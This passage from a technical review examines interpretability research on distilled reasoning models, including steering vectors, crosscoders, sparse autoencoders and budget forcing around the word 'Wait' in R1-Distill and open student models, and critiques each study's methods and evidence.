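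Their controls make this more convincing. The vector did much better than the average activation, random noise, or the vectors for deduction and problem setup. It also doesn't simply raise the probability of "Wait". When the team converted the base model's layer-10 vector directly into word scores, backtracking words did not stand out. But noise alone produced some extra "Wait"s, so any replication needs the same noise control.

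The measurement, a count of the keyword "wait", is less solid. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. At the highest strength in the comparison, it classified only 48% that way. The team's own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%. Some of the "Wait"s that steering adds probably don't mark backtracking. The direction is also active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and the team suspects that it is one of several triggers.

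Another problem with treating the 0.74 similarity as evidence of a backtracking concept in the base model is that both vectors came from the same text and labels, in two models that differ only by fine-tuning. The models' activations at an early layer would probably be similar for almost any contrast. The causal result matters more. It shows that Llama-3.1-8B's activations encode something about the text before a change of approach, which could be that the argument has stalled or just the rhythm of informal monologue.

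Because the training data are hidden, it is unclear what connected this direction to backtracking, though R1's traces are the obvious candidate. One test would be to fine-tune two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one on OpenThoughts-114K as published and one on the same traces with the backtracking passages removed. If the base model's vector produced backtracking only in the first copy, that would show that those passages made the connection.

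Researchers could repeat the test with less compute by using models that are already trained. OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the first was trained on reasoning traces from R1 and the second on traces from QwQ. Researchers could compute one vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and add it to the activations of both students. If it worked in both, the finding would extend to a second model family and wouldn't depend on R1 as the teacher.

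Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Zhu and colleagues of the earlier evaluation study) disagree with Ward's team about the base model. In *From Emergence to Control*, they report that a reflection vector works in both the distilled and the pretrained model. They compared the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500. The pretrained model reflected in only 0.6% of its responses. When they gave it the distilled model's trace up to just before "wait" and let it continue, it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

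These results may not contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues took activations from the token immediately before "wait", where a vector is more likely to directly raise the probability of that word. They compared identical tokens, such as full stops, with and without a following "wait", so differences between the tokens themselves can't explain the result. But their vector may still make the base model write the word, while Ward's affects an earlier step in the process that leads to it. Llama's and Qwen's pretraining data may also have contained different amounts of reflective text.

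The 18.6% is ambiguous because a model given several paragraphs of "Okay, so I need to" will tend to continue in that style, and "Wait" is part of the style. Rewriting the prefix as textbook prose with the same steps would separate the effect of the style from the effect of the steps. The comparison also uses a slightly wrong base model. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training and could have reflected more or less often than the model tested. Rerunning the test on the correct model would be easy.

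### What comes just before "Wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, did not choose a behaviour in advance. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. For each feature $j$, they then estimated its contribution to the next word being "wait":

$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

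$M(x)$ is the total probability of the various spellings of "wait" after text $x$, and the second term is the same probability with the feature switched off. They averaged the difference over 620 responses that stopped just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The features that make "Wait" more likely were mostly active around backtracking, often on "Wait" or "But". Turning them up tended to produce strings like "WaitWait", which suggests that many of them encode little more than the word. The features that make "Wait" less likely were more varied. Some were active when the model was wrapping up, others when it was returning to an earlier step. More of these suppressing features than of the promoting ones appeared only in the distilled model, so distillation may have taught it when not to write "Wait" as well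 as when to. The team warns that this sorting into base, shared and distilled features is imperfect.

The steering evidence is thin. The team first steered all 100 features on a single problem, about three primes that add up to 100. It then tested four of them on 100 MATH500 problems. The unsteered model had solved 81 of these, while the steered model solved between 79 and 84 with three of the features and 61 with the fourth. Responses grew by 21% to 45% with all four, but the extra reflective text didn't clearly improve accuracy.

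A feature that only the distilled model has could come from any of DeepSeek's 804,745 examples, including the general ones. OpenThinker-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good pair for tracing such a feature to its training text, because they don't have the changed position encoding that complicates using OpenR1-Distill-7B.

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the same moment layer by layer in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which words are already likely at those layers. The models answered 200 school mathematics problems and used "Wait" 535 and 1,553 times respectively.

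In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, layers 8 to 15 contain a direction for how long to think. In layers 16 to 21, connecting words such as "but" and "so" compete. "Wait" becomes likely only in layers 22 to 27. Qwen3-4B-Thinking goes through the same three stages at different depths. Steering along the early direction towards brief thinking shifted the middle layers from "but" to "so" and made "Wait" less likely at the end, so the early stage seems to affect the later ones.

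The label on the first stage is somewhat doubtful. Du and colleagues found that direction by comparing prompts that ask for "detailed" reasoning with ones that ask for "concise" reasoning, and it decodes to words like "detailed" and "concise", so it may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Both models are also from the Qwen family, so their agreement could come from Qwen's pretraining.

The open students can check this finding better than the others, because OpenR1-Distill-7B is the closest match for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Running the same analysis on it and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would show which stages exist before distillation. An early direction for length would be unsurprising in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since any model has to respond to a request for a short answer. The late rise of "Wait" is more likely to appear only after distillation.

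### Does distillation teach when to reason, or how?

If the starting model already has the skills that reasoning requires, training might only teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to build a reasoning model from a base model and a few steering vectors. They tried this on nine pairs of models, four of which matched an R1-Distill student with its correct starting model.

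The researchers first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences, which sorted them into 5 to 15 kinds of step. Next, they fed the reasoning model's responses to the base model and found where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each kind of step, they optimised a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. Finally, they had the base model generate its own responses. Wherever its next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's, they used the autoencoder to select a kind of step and added the matching vector.

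The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The fairest comparison is among three models that all began as Qwen2.5-32B. These are the MATH500 results, in percent:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
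| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 | 23.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 | 22.7 |

The title therefore fits models trained only by reinforcement learning. For R1-Distill, the team concludes that distillation adds or changes reasoning steps. This seems to conflict with Ward's result, but both can be true if distillation reuses existing directions within new mechanisms that a single vector can't reproduce.

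The averages in the abstract are about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The first is a mean over three benchmarks, but the second matches the mean over only two of them. Over all three, the R1-Distill models average 8.5%, so the gap is slightly larger than in the abstract.

The paper gives every model 2,048 tokens per response, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scores 93.4% on MATH500, above the 92.8% that DeepSeek reports for the 7B student. This is hard to explain, because R1's students usually need more than 2,048 tokens. If the R1-Distill scores are too high, the measured gap between the base models and R1-Distill is too wide, and the share of it that the hybrids close is too small. That can't account for the whole difference between the R1-Distill and Open-Reasoner-Zero results, because at 32B the hybrid gained 5.4 points over the base model with R1-Distill's vectors and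 20.7 with Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

A more serious possibility is that the method measures writing style. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model's own writing, while distillation replaces it with R1's. The vectors are trained to predict the reasoning model's exact next token, which is harder when its prose differs from the base model's, whether or not the reasoning also differs. The R1-Distill hybrid needed steering on about twice as many tokens, which is consistent with this explanation. Venhoff and colleagues concede that the low recovery could come from how they optimised the vectors.

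s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B would help here. Both began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned from R1, one from 1,000 traces and the other from 114,000. If distillation gradually installs new steps, the hybrid should close more of the gap for s1.1-32B. If the obstacle is R1's prose, a thousand traces may already be enough to create it, and the two students should look alike. A third student, trained on R1 traces that a model has rewritten in Qwen's ordinary style, would test the explanation directly.

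*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports a related result in models from 1.5B to 32B. It describes reasoning as movement between a few hidden states, and finds that transplanting a reasoning model's dynamics into a base model improves its performance on hard problems. This supports the idea that base models can use borrowed control signals. Repeating the transplant with students of R1, QwQ and Gemini would show how much the signals depend on the teacher.

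### Making s1-32B write "Wait"

Budget forcing changes the text and leaves the activations alone. In Muennighoff and colleagues' method, the software does the following:

1. It lets s1-32B write its trace and counts the tokens.
2. If the count reaches a maximum, it inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer.
3. If the model tries to end its thinking early, the software blocks the marker and writes "Wait" instead. The model continues from there.
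4. After a set number of these extensions, it allows the marker and the model answers.

The team compared two forced extensions with different words:

| After blocking the marker twice | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Add nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

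"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one problem on AIME. Each of the three words raised the GPQA Diamond score by four questions. Adding a word seems better than adding nothing, which lost 14 problems on MATH500.

The headline improvement on AIME 2024, from 50.0% to 56.7%, is two problems. If "Wait" had no real effect and each changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, two changes would both be gains a quarter of the time. The same model gained three problems on AIME 2025. If no result got worse on either exam, the probability of all five changes being gains by chance would be 1 in 32. That is more encouraging, but the team tried several numbers of extensions, and picking the best one makes a lucky result more likely. Gains also levelled off by six extensions, and too many could send the model into loops.

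This work doesn't show that backtracking explains a substantial part of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models, though Ward and colleagues cite it for that claim. Fine-tuning raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0% without any added "Wait", and the experiment never removed the backtracking that s1-32B does on its own. Better evidence comes from Li, Cao and colleagues, who trained students on traces without reflective keywords. Those students kept most of their gain.

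Wu (2025) makes a broader objection in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*. Muennighoff's team plots accuracy rising with thinking time, and Wu argues that most of the rise comes from the maximum in step 2. A low maximum cuts off long solutions, so raising it improves the score of almost any model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained on s1K, shows the same curve. In Wu's view, R1-Zero's accuracy grew because training made it better at using more tokens, while s1-32B's curve mostly shows how much accuracy it loses when its reasoning is cut short.

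Wu also added "Wait" to several models on AIME 2024. These are averages of three runs, and the last two columns give the share of cases in which the second "Wait" changed nothing:

| Model | Initial | One "Wait" | Two | Same answer | Same text, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 87.8 | 12.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 55.6 |

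The starting model gained two correct answers in 90 attempts. For s1-32B, Wu used the published outputs with up to seven extensions. The score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept switching its answer to one problem. After one "Wait", it solved one of two problems on which its answers were unstable, and after two it solved the other instead.

The criticism of the curve is persuasive. The R1-Distill test is less so, because Wu seems to have added "Wait" after a complete response and then sent the whole conversation back to the model. s1's method adds the word inside the trace, before the model gives its answer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still presents budget forcing as evidence that s1-32B improves with more test-time compute. That is true of the curve as a whole, but the curve is weak evidence about the effect of "Wait".

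R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's repetition may come from its training data. If R1 often writes "Wait" after reaching an answer and then confirms it, a student would learn that a late "Wait" introduces a confirmation. s1.1-32B also learned from R1, and adding "Wait" did not change its AIME 2025 score. Anyone can count how often the answer changes in its 1,000 training traces when "Wait" follows a stated answer. The same count on Gemini's traces would show whether s1-32B learned to use the word more flexibly.

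### A full test on s1.1-32B

The simplest check on where "Wait" comes from is to count it in three places: the R1 traces in s1K-1.1, the output of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the output of s1.1-32B. Responses differ greatly in length, so the useful figure is a rate,

$$r = 1000 \times \frac{\text{number of "Wait"s}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

with the same tokenizer throughout. The two models should answer the same new questions, because s1.1-32B may have memorised parts of the traces for its training questions. The s1 team's larger pool has thousands of questions of similar difficulty. Difficulty has to match because students use more reflective words on harder problems. Responses stuck in a loop should be left out, since one of them could contain hundreds of "Wait"s.

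Nobody seems to have published these three counts together. The rates below are invented to show how to read them:

| Pattern | s1K-1.1 traces | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 6 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Amplification | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Unclear | 6 | 2 | 6 |

In the first row, the habit is almost absent before training and appears at the teacher's rate afterward, as expected from imitation. In the second, the student shows the habit far more often than its traces do. Imitation alone wouldn't produce that, so the traces must have strengthened a tendency the starting model already had. In the third, a moderate habit rises to the teacher's level, which fits either explanation.

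Li, Cao and colleagues' keyword counts for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were near zero, which already makes the second row look unlikely. Measuring such a low starting rate properly takes a lot of text, since at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, a million tokens would contain only about ten "Wait"s.

Even if the starting model almost never writes "Wait", the word could be its second or third most likely choice at the right moments. The next step is to feed it R1's traces and record the probability it gives to "Wait" at the start of each sentence. If this is 3% where R1 wrote the word and 0.01% elsewhere, the starting model already distinguishes those places, and training mainly raised the probability enough for the word to appear. If it is 0.01% in both, the student learned the placement from R1. Only the first "Wait" in each trace should count, because the model can predict later ones from the pattern in the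 preceding text.

Retraining would give the clearest answer. Someone could remove half of the "Wait" passages from s1K-1.1, remove the same amount of other text from a second copy, and train a student on each. If students copy the rate in their training data, the first should use "Wait" roughly half as often as the second. If the two used it almost equally often, a few hundred examples would be enough to bring out the habit, and the exact number of "Wait"s in DeepSeek's hidden data would matter much less than it now seems to.

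## Internal features of reasoning in models with known traces

Researchers have also looked for features that represent self-checking or deduction, and studied how a trace shapes the final answer, mostly in DeepSeek's own R1-Distill models. The closest equivalent with public training data is a very small adapter trained on s1K-1.1, the s1 team's set of a thousand questions with answers from R1.

### Features found only in the distilled model

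Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students with their base models. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on middle-layer activations from a mix of text, half from the general web and half from OpenThoughts-114K (200 million tokens). OpenThoughts-114K provided another project's R1 traces in place of the ones DeepSeek withheld.

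A crosscoder gives each feature two vectors, one per model. Baek and Tegmark compared their lengths:

$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_S\|_1}{\|\mathbf{w}_B\|_1 + \|\mathbf{w}_S\|_1}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_S$ is the feature's vector in the student, $\mathbf{w}_B$ is its vector in the base model, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. A score of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that only the student has it. Most features scored close to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 features at each extreme. Its labels for the features with the highest scores included self-reflection, where the model flags a step as possibly wrong and corrects it, and verification, where it checks a result.

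To test whether such features affect what the model writes, they used four groups of words: "Wait"; "Therefore" and "Thus"; "Alternatively"; and "But" and "However". For each group, they switched off the most frequent features that fired on those words and had a score above 0.5. The student became much less likely to write the words, while the base model hardly changed.

That comparison is somewhat biased towards the conclusion. A score above 0.5 means that the feature's vector is longer in the student, so switching the feature off removes more from the student's activations than from the base model's. Removing vectors of equal length from both models would be fairer. The crosscoder can also exaggerate how many features are unique. Its training loss penalises the length of both vectors, which pushes the base model's vector towards zero when a feature matters little in that model. The crosscoder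 could therefore miss a weak version of self-reflection in the base model.

The 14B student had a higher average score than the two smaller ones, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger students develop more features of their own. But DeepSeek started the 14B student from a general model and the smaller two from mathematics models. The general model may simply have had more to learn from traces that are mostly mathematics and code.

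The same problem affects their test of how neatly each model arranges related words, such as man, woman, king and queen. The 14B student did better than its base model on every relation tested, but the 1.5B student generally did worse than its base model.

Steering a student with a single feature made it question itself at length when working out 5 − 1, and steering with another made it answer a number-sequence puzzle briskly. These are individual examples, so they don't show how reliably this steering works.

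OpenThinker-7B would be a good model for repeating the crosscoder analysis because it was trained on OpenThoughts-114K. The analysis would then use the same text that the student was trained on.

### Thinking compared with answering directly

An R1-Distill model answers without a trace if the software leaves its reasoning block empty. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this to compare the two modes in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained a separate SAE for each mode on layer 13, each with 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active at once. They used the model's own responses to 103,000 mathematics problems as training text, which came to 108 million tokens with thinking and 65 million without.

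Cheng and colleagues then looked at the 20 features with the most total activity in each mode. With thinking, the average activation was lower (about 9.0, against 11.7 without) but the peaks were higher (about 75, against 60). In thinking mode, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on AMC problems and all 100 on OlympiadBench. It often fired during trial-and-error calculation and near phrases such as "Let's see". In direct mode, the leading feature's share of the 100 strongest activations rose from 37 to 100 as the problems got harder. They conclude that thinking follows a stable pathway at every level of difficulty, while direct answering adapts.

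The numbers are hard to compare across modes because the two SAEs were trained on different text, with different batch sizes and numbers of epochs. Either SAE could have larger activations for reasons unrelated to how the model reasons. Training one SAE on both kinds of response would avoid this. The thinking SAE was also probably trained on only part of most traces, since 108 million tokens is about one 1,024-token stretch per problem.

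The causal test suppressed three of the most active features while the model was writing its trace:

| Feature suppressed | Reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens | LaTeX per 1,000 tokens | Answers still in the required box | Length | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | 0% | +454% | −63% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | 10% | +410% | −37% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | 0% | +107% | −42% |

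Cheng and colleagues interpret the first row as compensation, in which the model keeps reflecting because its reasoning has been blocked. A simpler explanation is that the model broke down. All three interventions produced long, repetitive text without a usable answer, and a model stuck in a loop can repeat "wait" as easily as any other word. These features were among the most active in the network, so suppressing them removes a lot of activation regardless of what they represent. Removing equally large random directions would show how much of the damage is specific to these features.

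Repeating the experiment on OpenR1-Distill-7B would test whether DeepSeek's general examples without traces contribute to the difference between modes. If the model's internal features in direct mode were much the same, those examples would be an unlikely source of the difference.

### How much does the answer depend on the trace?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, tested whether traces affect the answer or are justifications with little effect on it. They made the Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B students skip the reasoning by filling the reasoning block with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. On MATH500 with greedy decoding, Llama-8B scored 94.1% with a trace and 77.5% without one, Qwen-7B scored 95.4% and 84.8%, and Qwen-1.5B scored 95.6% and 86.8%.

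These figures exclude responses that ran past 10,000 tokens or had the wrong format. In the team's main run, which sampled tokens at random, the Llama student failed to finish 88 of 500 responses with a trace and only 10 without one, and 355 problems remained in the comparison. The 88 unfinished traces are 17.6% of the test, about the size of the accuracy gap. The benefit of reasoning within a 10,000-token budget is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, although the student would probably have got many of those 88 problems wrong without a trace too.

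The team next measured attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. In all three students, some heads in the middle layers attended strongly to the trace while the model wrote its answer. Their attention moved through the trace in step with the answer and often stopped at "wait" or "alternatively", words that often mark the end of a complete solution. These heads overlapped little with those already known for copying patterns or retrieving facts from long texts.

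One of these heads helped explain why the 1.5B student dropped a constant from an algebra answer after writing "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, the student's attention at that point fell mostly on nearby words, but this head attended to an earlier statement that the cubic term was zero. The student had apparently applied that statement to the constant.

Attention alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace, so Zhang and colleagues also used activation patching. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, for instance whether a pentagon or a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how far the answer moved:

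$$\text{effect} = \frac{d - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two candidate answers after patching, and the other terms are the same difference in the two original runs. An effect of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. In the example they show in detail, patching one token in the trace had an effect of up to about 0.5. If the two original runs favoured their answers equally strongly, that would leave the model undecided.

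The team patched the answer token itself, in a concluding phrase they had standardised at the end of the trace. The experiment therefore shows that the model takes its final answer from the conclusion it has already written, but not whether the earlier steps mattered. Patching an intermediate result in a longer calculation would be more informative. The samples were small, with 59 to 67 question pairs for the two larger students and 22 for the 1.5B student, and a final check then removed some of these.

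Nobody seems to have repeated the patching on an open student, but *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied attention heads in models with known training data. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the starting model of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on OpenR1-Math-220k and on a set of school mathematics problems, using supervised fine-tuning for one version and reinforcement learning for another. It then mapped the heads that became important for AIME and AMC problems and compared them with those in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Far fewer new heads became important after reinforcement learning, and some of these also appeared after fine-tuning and in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

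Two random sets of 50 heads from the model's 336 would share about seven, so this overlap should be judged against that number. For studying reasoning distillation, it is more useful to compare the fine-tuned version with DeepSeek's student, since both learned from R1's traces. If they share many more heads than expected by chance, the published mathematics traces are enough to make the model use those heads.

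### A student whose changes fit in 448 numbers

Full fine-tuning changes billions of weights slightly, so the changes that matter are hard to find. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) made the change as small as they could by training a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K-1.1 for five epochs. Its trainable parameters were less than 0.03% of the model's. Jake Ward also led the earlier study of the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

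At rank 1, the addition to each weight matrix $W$ consists of just two vectors:

$$W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{b}, \qquad s = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ maps the input $\mathbf{x}$ to a single number, $s$. The model then adds $\mathbf{b}$, scaled by $s$, to the output. Since $\mathbf{b}$ is fixed, $s$ alone determines what this part of the adapter adds at a given token.

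The model has 64 layers. Each layer has three adapted matrices in its MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and four in its attention mechanism. Each adapted matrix produces one number per token, so there are 192 numbers from the MLPs and 256 from attention. A researcher can record all 448 for each token while the model solves a problem.

The adapter recovers most of what full fine-tuning on the same data achieves:

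| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

On AIME, the adapter gained eight problems and full fine-tuning gained eleven. One problem more or less for the adapter would change its share of the full fine-tuning gain to 82% or 64%, so the difference in this share between the three tests may not mean much.

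To interpret the adapter's directions, the team collected the 64 training passages that activated each one most. GPT-5-mini described what the passages had in common and rated how consistent the pattern was. The directions were about as consistent as neurons from the original model's MLPs, but they fired more often on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. One direction fired on "Wait" and the punctuation around it.

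The team then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers, allowing 16 active features per token. About 2,000 features remained after they removed those that never fired. GPT-5-mini rated 62% of the remaining features as having one clear meaning and another 22% as broad but consistent. It rated 22% of the individual directions as having one clear meaning.

The 62% measures how consistently a feature fires, not whether it is related to reasoning. The examples include a feature for "Hmm" in passages of hesitation, but also features for "is" in mathematical definitions, the formula for the volume of a sphere, and "closed" in topology. By activity, most features belonged to a few groups, such as mathematical operators, numbers, formatting and words that direct an argument.

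Switching off parts of the adapter showed that its MLP parts matter more than its attention parts. The adapted model still beat the starting model without the attention parts, but without the MLP parts it did badly on all three tests and scored below the starting model on one. Layers 44 to 46 and layer 62 had the largest effects on the model's predictions.

Two things complicate this result. The MLP matrices are larger, so their adapters have three times as many trainable parameters as the attention adapters, based on the model's dimensions. The two sets were also trained together, so removing one leaves the other in a setting it wasn't trained for. A fairer comparison would train MLP-only and attention-only adapters separately, with equal numbers of parameters.

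The result is compatible with the attention findings from R1-Distill. A head can become important because training has changed the activations it receives, even if its own weights stay the same. The heads that Zhang and colleagues found might already exist in an ordinary Qwen model but have no trace to attend to there. Running the same attention analysis on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a finished trace as input would test this.

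The steering experiment was inconclusive. The team had to amplify a direction to more than 50 times its normal strength before the model's behaviour noticeably changed, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. This is weak evidence of what the direction does at normal strength, especially since random noise can also produce extra "Wait"s. The evidence that individual directions cause reasoning behaviour is therefore weaker here than for the steering vectors in R1-Distill models, although the adapter as a whole clearly raises accuracy.

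### What the published traces make possible

Ward and colleagues searched the whole training set for the passages that activate each feature. Their adapter and s1K-1.1 are both public, so anyone can repeat the search. The sphere-volume feature is a good one to check. If the formula occurs in only three of the thousand examples, the feature may be a trace of a few memorised solutions, whereas a feature for checking results that fires in hundreds of examples across many subjects is more likely to reflect a general habit. For a feature in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, researchers can search OpenThoughts-114K for similar passages, but they can't find out how often such passages appeared in the data DeepSeek used to train the model.

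Researchers can also retrain the same student. Two runs with different random seeds would show which features recur, and a run without the passages that activate a feature would show whether the feature depends on them. They could also train the student on the original s1K, which has Gemini's traces. Features that appear with both teachers probably come from the questions or the starting model, while those that appear only with R1's traces could reflect R1's style.

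A model trained on a thousand examples may lack much of what R1-Distill has. Ward and colleagues note that their dataset has only about 10 million tokens and that training on larger datasets probably produces circuits (groups of components that work together) that training on theirs does not. DeepSeek used about 800 times as many examples and covered code and general tasks far more thoroughly. If the adapter lacks a feature of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the training data may have been too limited or too narrow, or a rank-1 adapter may be too small to represent the feature.

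Two fully fine-tuned students of R1, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, could help separate these explanations. OpenThinker-32B was trained on more examples, so a feature that appears in it but not in s1.1-32B would suggest that the extra examples matter. A feature that appears in s1.1-32B but not in the rank-1 adapter would suggest that the adapter was too small.

### Do the features track reasoning or wording?

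Words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" are far more common in traces than in other text, so any feature described above as a reasoning feature may be detecting only those words. Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire much more on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to keep firing when the reasoning is reworded.

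One study compared 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from s1K-1.1 with passages of web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, it selected the 100 features that differed most between the two. It then inserted three of the words that most activated a feature, or a few short phrases, into the web text and measured whether the feature became more active. One of the models was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained partly on OpenThoughts-114K. Of the 100 features selected for this model using s1K-1.1, the insertions had a large effect on 46, a medium or small effect on 31, and none on 23. When the features were selected using a broader question-and-answer dataset, the insertions had a large effect on 25 and none on 41.

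Features that passed this step faced a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects, then wrote two kinds of possible counterexample, text that fits the proposal but involves no reasoning and paraphrases of the reasoning passages that had activated the feature. The test ran for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features tested met all three conditions. Typical features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

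Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that an activation during reasoning has a fixed part, such as a signal for "wait", and a variable part spread over $k-1$ directions. An SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of feature activity. In their simplified model, the share of the variable part's energy that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

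where $b$ is the size of the variable part. If $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the limit is 48% for 100 directions and 0.3% for 900. A fixed signal of size 1 would keep 90% of its strength in both cases.

The argument assumes that the only stable part of the activation is a word. If backtracking had its own fixed direction, the SAE should keep it, by the same formula. Steering vectors suggest that R1-Distill models have such a direction, although those vectors may also partly encode particular words.

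The experiments are more convincing than the theory, but the standard is very strict. A real backtracking feature could reasonably respond to "Wait" as one sign among several, and would then fail the second condition. Ma and colleagues accept that features may mix wording with reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features. Gemini's verdicts were also less certain for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on s1K-1.1 than for any other model on that text, with high confidence for only 14 of the 20 features tested. Running the same procedure on features that almost everyone accepts, such as one for medical text, would help show whether any feature can pass.

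Their small steering test adds little evidence. Amplifying each of three features in Google's Gemma-3-12B lowered its GPQA Diamond score from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the intervention damaged the format of the answers.

The objection affects some studies of R1-Distill more than others. It applies most to Baek and Tegmark, because they chose features by the words they fire on and then measured the probability of those words. It also applies to Cheng and colleagues, who measured reflection by counting phrases. The attention and patching results are largely unaffected because they don't depend on naming a feature. The rank-1 adapter's gain in accuracy holds whatever its features mean, but the descriptions of those features are based on the passages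 that activate them most and have not been tested with paraphrases or inserted words.

### Longer passages and rewritten traces

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond to Ma's objection by arguing that the usual SAE covers too little text. Their example is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", where no single word, such as "wait", signals the change of plan. They trained SAEs on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the telltale words, their best version for this task still detected 66% of backtracking passages, while two ordinary SAEs, which read one token at a time, detected less than 5%.

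That suggests a model can represent backtracking apart from its usual vocabulary, and that the ordinary method misses it. The 66% should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that always fires would find every case. The model tested, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, is neither an R1-Distill model nor an open student. The result shows that a base model can recognise a change of plan in text, but not that it uses the same feature to change its own plan.

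*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) takes a similar approach, encoding one reasoning step at a time. It tests whether the features predict a step's correctness, logicality, length and first word. Success in predicting length and first word would be compatible with Ma's objection, so correctness is the more important test.

Other recent work uses the published traces mainly as text for studying models that never trained on them. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), for example, trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of OpenThoughts-114K. This is a sensible use of a large public dataset, but it gives up the main advantage of an open student, which is that researchers can change the wording of the traces and retrain the model.

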